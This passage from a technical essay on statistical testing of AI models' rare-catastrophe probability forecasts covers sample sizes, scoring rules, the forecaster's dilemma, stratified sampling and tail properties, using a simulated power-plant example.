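With fewer catastrophes, the normal approximation can be badly misleading. Under the Brier score, answers of 0 and 0.002 are equally wrong when the right answer is 0.001, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference only 5% of the time. With 3,000 outcomes, a standard test based on this approximation finds one about 20% of the time, nearly always in favor of the model that answers 0. It favors that model whenever the sample has one explosion or none, because the score differences then vary so little that the test greatly underestimates the uncertainty in their average.

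Serafini and colleagues found similar problems when they simulated earthquakes in 8,993 areas of Italy. Their 95% confidence intervals for the difference in log score between two forecasts contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. For the Brier score, the intervals were too narrow or too wide, depending on the rival forecast.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the normal approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It also finds that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, performs poorly on small samples. If a sample contains no catastrophes, the bootstrap can't help, because no resample will contain one either. For catastrophes, even several thousand outcomes may be too few.

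Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, study tests of whether a measurement is related to a rare event. They prove that when events are a vanishing share of the data, the precision of these tests depends on the number of events, not the total sample size. When they kept the number of events at 100 and increased the total sample from 200 to 2,000, the power leveled off well below 100%, but it quickly approached 100% when half of the growing sample were events. Keeping every event and only about five non-events for each gave nearly the same power as the full sample.

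Their proof doesn't cover scoring rules, but the calculation for the plants leads to the same conclusion. A report that a model was tested on 10,000 worlds therefore means little unless it also gives the number of worlds in which the catastrophe could happen.

### Why a million runs of one world don't help

Simulating even a million storms at one plant reveals almost nothing about how well the models do across the generator's plants.

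Suppose an experimenter has the computing power for about 31,000 storm runs and simulates 1,000 storms at each of 31 plants. There is a 53% chance that none of the plants has a shared line. In that case, none of the runs ends in an explosion, and the model that answers 0 gets a perfect score. Treating the runs as independent would then make the evidence for the wrong model look overwhelming.

To find the best balance, we can split the variance of the average outcome into two parts. With n worlds and R runs in each, it is

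(B + W/R)/n,

where B is the variance of the true frequency between worlds and W is the average variance of outcomes within a world. More runs per world reduce only the second part. For the plants, B is 0.000049 and W is 0.00095, which gives these sample sizes for the comparison between 0.001 and 0:

| Storm runs per plant | Plants needed | Total storm runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,300 | 31,300 |
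| 10 | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 1,840 | 184,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,570 | 1.57 million |
| True frequency known | 1,540 | None |

If runs are the only cost, one run per plant is best. But a new plant also requires training data and another answer from each model, which may cost far more than a storm run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the cheapest number of runs per world:

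R = √((W/B) × (cost of a world/cost of a run)).

If a plant takes 1,000 times the resources of a storm run, the experimenter should simulate about 140 storms at each plant. If they can calculate the true frequency from the rules, they don't need to simulate any storms.

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of variance by giving 16 language models 99 programming problems and running each model five times per problem with each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would have reduced the variance of a typical model's score by a factor of only 1.34, because a model either always solved or always failed most problems. For the plants, the factor is about 20, because one storm provides little information about a plant's true frequency.

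Treating every run as independent produced confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, the data couldn't distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in the ranking.

The same reasoning applies to pathways. All 1,540 plants test the same held-out pathway, a storm that cuts a shared power line. A model might recognize shared lines well and miss every other kind of hidden danger. To measure how well a model anticipates unseen catastrophes in general, the experimenter needs many pathways, and these 1,540 plants count as only one.

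### How much the scoring rule matters

In the earthquake contest, the choice between the Brier and log scores made little difference. It matters more when a model answers 0, because a single explosion then gives an infinite loss under the log score. The table shows how many plants a test needs to distinguish a wrong answer from the right one, 0.001, with 80% power. For an answer of 0 under the log score, this is the number needed for an 80% chance of at least one explosion. The other figures use the normal approximation.

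| Wrong answer | Brier, one outcome per plant | Log, one outcome per plant | Brier, known frequencies | Log, known frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,000 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 80 |
| 0.0001 | 39,000 | 21,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 0.002 | 31,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Detecting a tenfold underestimate takes about half as many plants with the log score as with the Brier score, but detecting an answer that is double the correct probability takes more. Underestimates are more dangerous for a guardrail, which is another reason to prefer the log score.

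Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, show how much power can vary between proper scoring rules. They studied forecasts of many related quantities, such as the output of a network of solar plants. They built 19 test cases, each pairing a true distribution with a flawed forecast, and made each flaw just large enough for the log score to detect it with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Then they tested four other proper rules on the same flaws.

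When a forecast missed the correlations between the quantities, the continuous ranked probability score, one of the most popular rules, had a power of only 8% to 9%. A test that ignored the data and declared a flaw at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. When a forecast had one cluster of outcomes too many or too few, none of the four rules had an average power above 13%. Marcotte and colleagues also found that researchers usually test such forecasts on 5 to 57 periods, which is often too few for these rules to detect the flaws.

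These results are about continuous quantities, so the percentages don't apply to explosions. But the results show that a proper scoring rule can be nearly useless at a realistic sample size, and that experimenters should check its power to detect the errors they care about.

A score that concentrates on extreme events may not give a test more power. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) compared such scores with ordinary ones in simulations with about five expected observations in the extreme range, and tests based on the ordinary log score had competitive power.

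### Errors in the reference answer

Under a proper scoring rule, unbiased errors in the reference answers don't change the average ranking of models, but they make a test less powerful and make every model look worse. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) makes this point about forecasts of price fluctuations, which nobody can observe directly. Squared error and a loss with the same formula as the Itakura–Saito loss preserve the ranking, although the average loss rises. Under seven other losses that researchers had used, the forecast that scores best could be anywhere from about a quarter of the true value to three times it. An experimenter who estimates true frequencies from a few runs can therefore compare models under a proper rule, but the average divergence will overstate each model's distance from the truth.

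A consistent error is worse, because more worlds don't remove it. Suppose a faulty simulator understates every true frequency by 10%. The comparison between 0.001 and 0 then takes about 1,950 plants instead of 1,540. If the simulator understates the frequencies by more than 50%, a larger test is only more likely to score 0 as the better answer.

Wrongly recorded outcomes have a similar effect. If the true probability of an explosion is 0.001 and the simulator records a false explosion in one of every 1,000 harmless runs, a model that answers 0.002 will score better than one that answers 0.001. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, propose including a model of the observation errors in the score. In a simulation, the experimenter can usually find and fix such errors, for example by inspecting a sample of the recorded explosions.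 Even a small sample would be enough here, since about half of them would be false.

### Reporting power before the test

Serafini and colleagues recommend checking whether a test could distinguish the forecasts before looking at any outcomes. This is especially easy with synthetic worlds, because the experimenter can run the whole test on artificial models whose errors they have chosen. They could do it in five steps:

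1. Choose the smallest error that matters, such as answering 0.0001 when the right answer is 0.001. If a guardrail will use the answers, this should be an error that would change its decisions.
2. Fix the reference answer, the scoring rule, the significance level, and the number of worlds and pathways.
3. Draw that many worlds from the generator and score two artificial models on them, one that gives the right answers and one that makes the chosen error. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and record how often the right model wins, how often the wrong one wins and how often there is no verdict.
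4. Repeat the exercise with two models that are equally wrong, such as ones that answer 0 and 0.002 under the Brier score. If the test declares a winner much more than 5% of the time, replace it with an exact one.
5. Publish the results with the expected number of positive cases.

For example, a test with 2,000 plants and known true frequencies would include about 40 plants with a shared line. By the normal approximation, it would have roughly 90% power to tell 0.001 from 0 under the Brier score. A test with 200 plants would include about four plants with a shared line and have roughly 17% power, so finding no significant difference between two models would be very weak evidence that they were equally good. The experimenter would need more plants, or a sample that deliberately included more of the dangerous ones.

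## Can the test be filled with more catastrophes without spoiling it?

A test with 31,300 storm runs contains only about 31 explosions, so nearly all the computing goes into runs without one. But scoring only the runs that ended in an explosion would spoil the test. An answer of q has a Brier loss of (1 − q)² in those runs, so a model that answers 1 for every plant would get a perfect score, while the Bayes-optimal answer, 0.001, would get almost the worst score possible.

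Keeping the harmless runs but counting explosions more heavily causes a milder version of the same problem. If each explosion counts w times as much as a harmless run, the answer with the best expected score is no longer p but

wp/(wp + 1 − p).

When p is 0.001, counting each explosion ten times makes 0.0099 the best answer, and counting each one 999 times makes it 0.5. This holds for every proper scoring rule, because the extra weight has the same effect as making explosions more common.

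### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* takes its title from this problem. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, even though the earthquake's estimated probability was only about 0.001. The scientists were later acquitted.

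The paper demonstrates the problem with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster uses the predictable part, while the unconditional forecaster uses only the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist also uses the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives log losses, so lower is better.

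| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks best on the largest outcomes. This reversal disappears when most of the variation in outcomes is predictable. Catastrophes are usually hard to predict, so a test of catastrophe forecasts is especially vulnerable to the reversal.

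The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters could change over time beat three others on both variables. But a simpler model came first when the comparison included only the worst tenth of quarters for growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

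Weather researchers have recently disagreed for this reason about whether AI models can forecast extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang et al., 2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. When only the records that occurred were scored, the physics-based model generally came first. It predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms. The AI model Aurora predicted only 0.38 times as many heat records as occurred, and it missed 73% of those that did occur. When false alarms also counted, the physics-based model did considerably worse than all three AI models on longer-range forecasts.

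### Weighted scoring rules

The last column of the table uses a weighted scoring rule, which emphasizes extreme outcomes without ignoring the others. If the outcome is above a threshold, the forecaster's score depends on the probability density they gave to that exact outcome. If it is below, the score depends on the total probability they gave to staying below. This penalizes the extremist for false alarms, which restores the correct ranking.

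*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) shows how to build such rules from two parts. One part scores the probability that the outcome falls in the extreme region, and the other scores the forecast of where in that region it falls. This is useful for quantities such as the peak pressure in a reactor or the number of deaths. If the question is whether a plant explodes, only the first part remains, and it is an ordinary Brier or log score. A weighted scoring rule therefore can't make a test with few explosions more informative about their probability.

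Even for measured quantities, weighting may add little power, as in the simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the threshold is very high, the sample may contain no outcome above it, and the forecast that gives extremes the lowest probability then wins automatically. Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations left out the case where weighting helps most, when a forecast is good in the region of interest but poor elsewhere.

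A weighted rule can also favor one kind of error. The score that Biegert and colleagues used penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and outcome are on opposite sides of the threshold and equally far from it. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), avoided this by recalibrating every model's forecasts before scoring them. After recalibration, AI models gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. But recalibration would be a poor choice for testing a guardrail's predictor, because it would remove the errors in probability that the test is meant to find.

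### Choosing worlds before the storm

The experimenter can select plants by their wiring before simulating any storms, instead of selecting runs by their outcomes. Suppose half the test plants have a shared line. The average true frequency is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and a model's correct answer of 0.001 looks 25 times too low. Always answering 0.001 gives an average Brier divergence from the true frequency of 1,201 millionths, the same as always answering 0.049. Every constant answer between 0.001 and 0.049 scores better.

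The experimenter can correct this in two ways. The first is to tell the models that half the plants have a shared line, which changes the Bayes-optimal probability to 0.025. The comparison is then fair, but the prompt reveals the wiring fault, and the right answer is no longer a small probability. A model could do well and still be unable to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

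The second is to tell the models nothing and weight the plants back to their proportions in the generator. Each plant's weight is its kind's share in the generator divided by its share in the test:

- shared line: 0.02/0.5 = 0.04
- separate lines: 0.98/0.5 = 1.96

This works because an average loss under one distribution equals a suitably weighted average under another, an identity that *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses. The weighted average true frequency is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.001, so 0.001 is again the best constant answer.

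Weighting keeps most of the benefit of the extra dangerous plants. Suppose the experimenter knows the true frequencies and compares always answering 0.001 with always answering 0. The first answer's advantage in Brier divergence is 99 millionths at a plant with a shared line and −1 millionth at a plant with separate lines. After weighting, these become 3.96 and −1.96 millionths. Their mean is still 1 millionth, but the standard deviation falls from 14 millionths to 2.96, so

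n = (2.80 × 2.96)² ≈ 70.

This reduces the number of plants required from about 1,500 to 70 when the frequencies are known, and from 31,300 to about 1,300 when each plant has one storm outcome instead.

The remaining noise in the 70-plant test comes from chance in how many plants of each kind it includes. If the experimenter fixes those numbers, one plant of each kind gives the exact difference between these two constant answers. Real models' answers will vary from plant to plant, so a real test needs more plants. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) uses a standard rule that gives each group, rare or common, a share of the sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. For single storm outcomes and constant answers, this rule puts the whole sample in plants with a shared line, since the others never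 explode. About 600 storms at those plants are enough, and they produce about 30 explosions.

A test with only dangerous plants would miss false alarms at safe ones, so the experimenter should include plenty of both. In the half-and-half test, each safe plant counts 49 times as much as a dangerous one, so a few unusual answers at safe plants can change the result.

If the reference is the Bayes-optimal probability under the generator's prior, the right answer has a divergence of zero at every plant, so it scores best without weights however many dangerous plants the test includes. The mix still affects how much each kind of error counts. Plants whose pumps slow down together make up 27.5% of the half-and-half test but only 5.9% of the generator's plants, so errors on them count more in the test.

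### Choosing by what the model can see

The experimenter can also select plants by that clue. Among plants that show it, 17% have a shared line, and the Bayes-optimal probability is 0.0085 whether the test includes ten such plants or ten thousand. The model sees the clue too, so selecting by it doesn't make a correct answer look wrong. If the true frequencies are known, it takes about 200 plants with the clue to show that answering 0.0085 is better than overlooking the clue and answering 0.001, compared with about 3,100 plants without selection.

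Selecting cases by the forecast itself is also legitimate, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* explains. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes how Australia's central bank did this to evaluate a language model that finds passages about wages. The bank sorted passages into ten groups by the model's probability, sampled 60 from each, and weighted each group's results by its share of all passages. This method was more likely to estimate performance accurately than a random sample. It would work less well for a model that gives dangerous plants the same low probability as safe ones, because the lowest groups would mix the dangerous plants with many safe ones.

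### Scoring the steps before the explosion

Scoring an earlier step in the pathway also provides more events. Suppose storms stop both pumps in half of the runs at plants with a shared line, and one in ten of those stoppages ends in an explosion because the operators usually restart a pump in time. The Bayes-optimal probability that both pumps stop is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the probability of an explosion. With one storm outcome per plant, distinguishing 0.01 from 0 takes about 3,100 plants, compared with 31,300 for the probability of an explosion.

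If the experimenter already knows the true frequencies, scoring the earlier step doesn't reduce the number of plants the test needs. It still takes about 1,500 to find enough with a shared line, because stoppages occur at exactly the same plants as explosions.

A good score on stoppages also leaves the last step untested. A model might correctly give both pumps a 1% chance of stopping but believe that only one stoppage in 1,000 causes an explosion. Its answer for an explosion would be 0.00001, a hundred times too low.

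The nuclear industry has the same gap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies "precursors", events at reactors that could have led to core damage. Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, defines them as events with a conditional probability of core damage, or an increase in that probability, of at least one in a million. One of the program's aims is a "partial validation" of current risk assessment. It can only be partial because a risk model supplies the probability of the remaining steps to core damage. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes how analysts enter the observed failures into a model of the plant and compute the probability that core damage follows.

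In a simulator, the experimenter can test the last step directly by asking for the probability of an explosion if both pumps have stopped. The right answer is 0.1, and about 350 stoppages are enough to distinguish it from 0.01. The experimenter can score only the runs in which both pumps stop without creating the forecaster's dilemma, because the question states that condition and either outcome can still follow. Starting these runs from saved states in which both pumps have just stopped, as in multilevel splitting, can save computing time.

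These questions reveal part of the pathway, so the experimenter should first ask for the overall probability in a separate conversation, then check that the answers are consistent. A model that gives 0.01 for a stoppage and 0.1 for an explosion after one should give at least 0.001 for an explosion overall. If its overall answer is much lower, it can estimate the steps but fails to combine them, which scoring the steps alone would miss. Questions about the steps also don't cover explosions that happen in another way, such as through a faulty valve.

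### What expected scores cannot measure

So far the catastrophe has been a single defined event, but an experimenter might instead want to know whether a model understands how bad things could get. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that expected scores can't reliably distinguish forecasts by tail properties like this one.

Suppose an explosion can kill up to 500 people, and plants with separate lines never explode. A forecast that gives any weight to a shared line has a worst case of 500 deaths, whether the weight is 2% or 2 in 100 million. The worst case of a mixture is the worst case of its most dangerous part. Brehmer and Strokorb call a property like this a max-functional. Other examples include indices used in extreme value theory to describe how slowly probability falls as outcomes get larger.

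Now let G be the true distribution of outcomes and F a forecast with a larger value of the max-functional, such as a higher worst case. Mix a small share λ of F into G. Under any proper scoring rule, the expected score of the mixture is worse than that of the truth by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × D(F, G),

where D(F, G) is the divergence from forecasting G when F is true. If D(F, G) is finite, a small enough λ makes the loss as small as we like, but the mixture's worst case is still that of F. A forecast can therefore have an almost perfect expected score and a completely wrong worst case. The theorem assumes that expected scores are finite and that mixtures of allowed forecasts are also allowed.

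*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proves that using several scoring rules together doesn't avoid the problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) reports that training on a weighted rule doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts of extremes either.

The probability of an explosion is the mean of an outcome coded 1 or 0, not a max-functional, so the theorem doesn't rule out scoring it. Brehmer and Strokorb give means as their simplest example of something a scoring function can measure. If a forecast for a plant with separate lines gives a weight of λ to a shared line, its probability of an explosion is 0.05λ. The Brier divergence is (0.05λ)², so a forecast with an almost perfect score must have almost the right probability, at least in absolute terms. The divergence between 0.001 and 0.002 is always one millionth,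 and a large enough test will detect it.

The experimenter can also score the probability of more than 100 deaths, or more than 400, as long as the question specifies the number. Each higher threshold adds a rarer event to the test, but no finite list of thresholds determines the probabilities a model assigns above the last one.

Allen and colleagues propose two checks of calibration above a high threshold. Outcomes above the threshold should occur as often as the model predicts, and their sizes should follow the predicted distribution. Both checks are necessary. For example, a model that gives every outcome above the threshold a tenth of its true probability would pass the check on sizes but fail the one on frequency.
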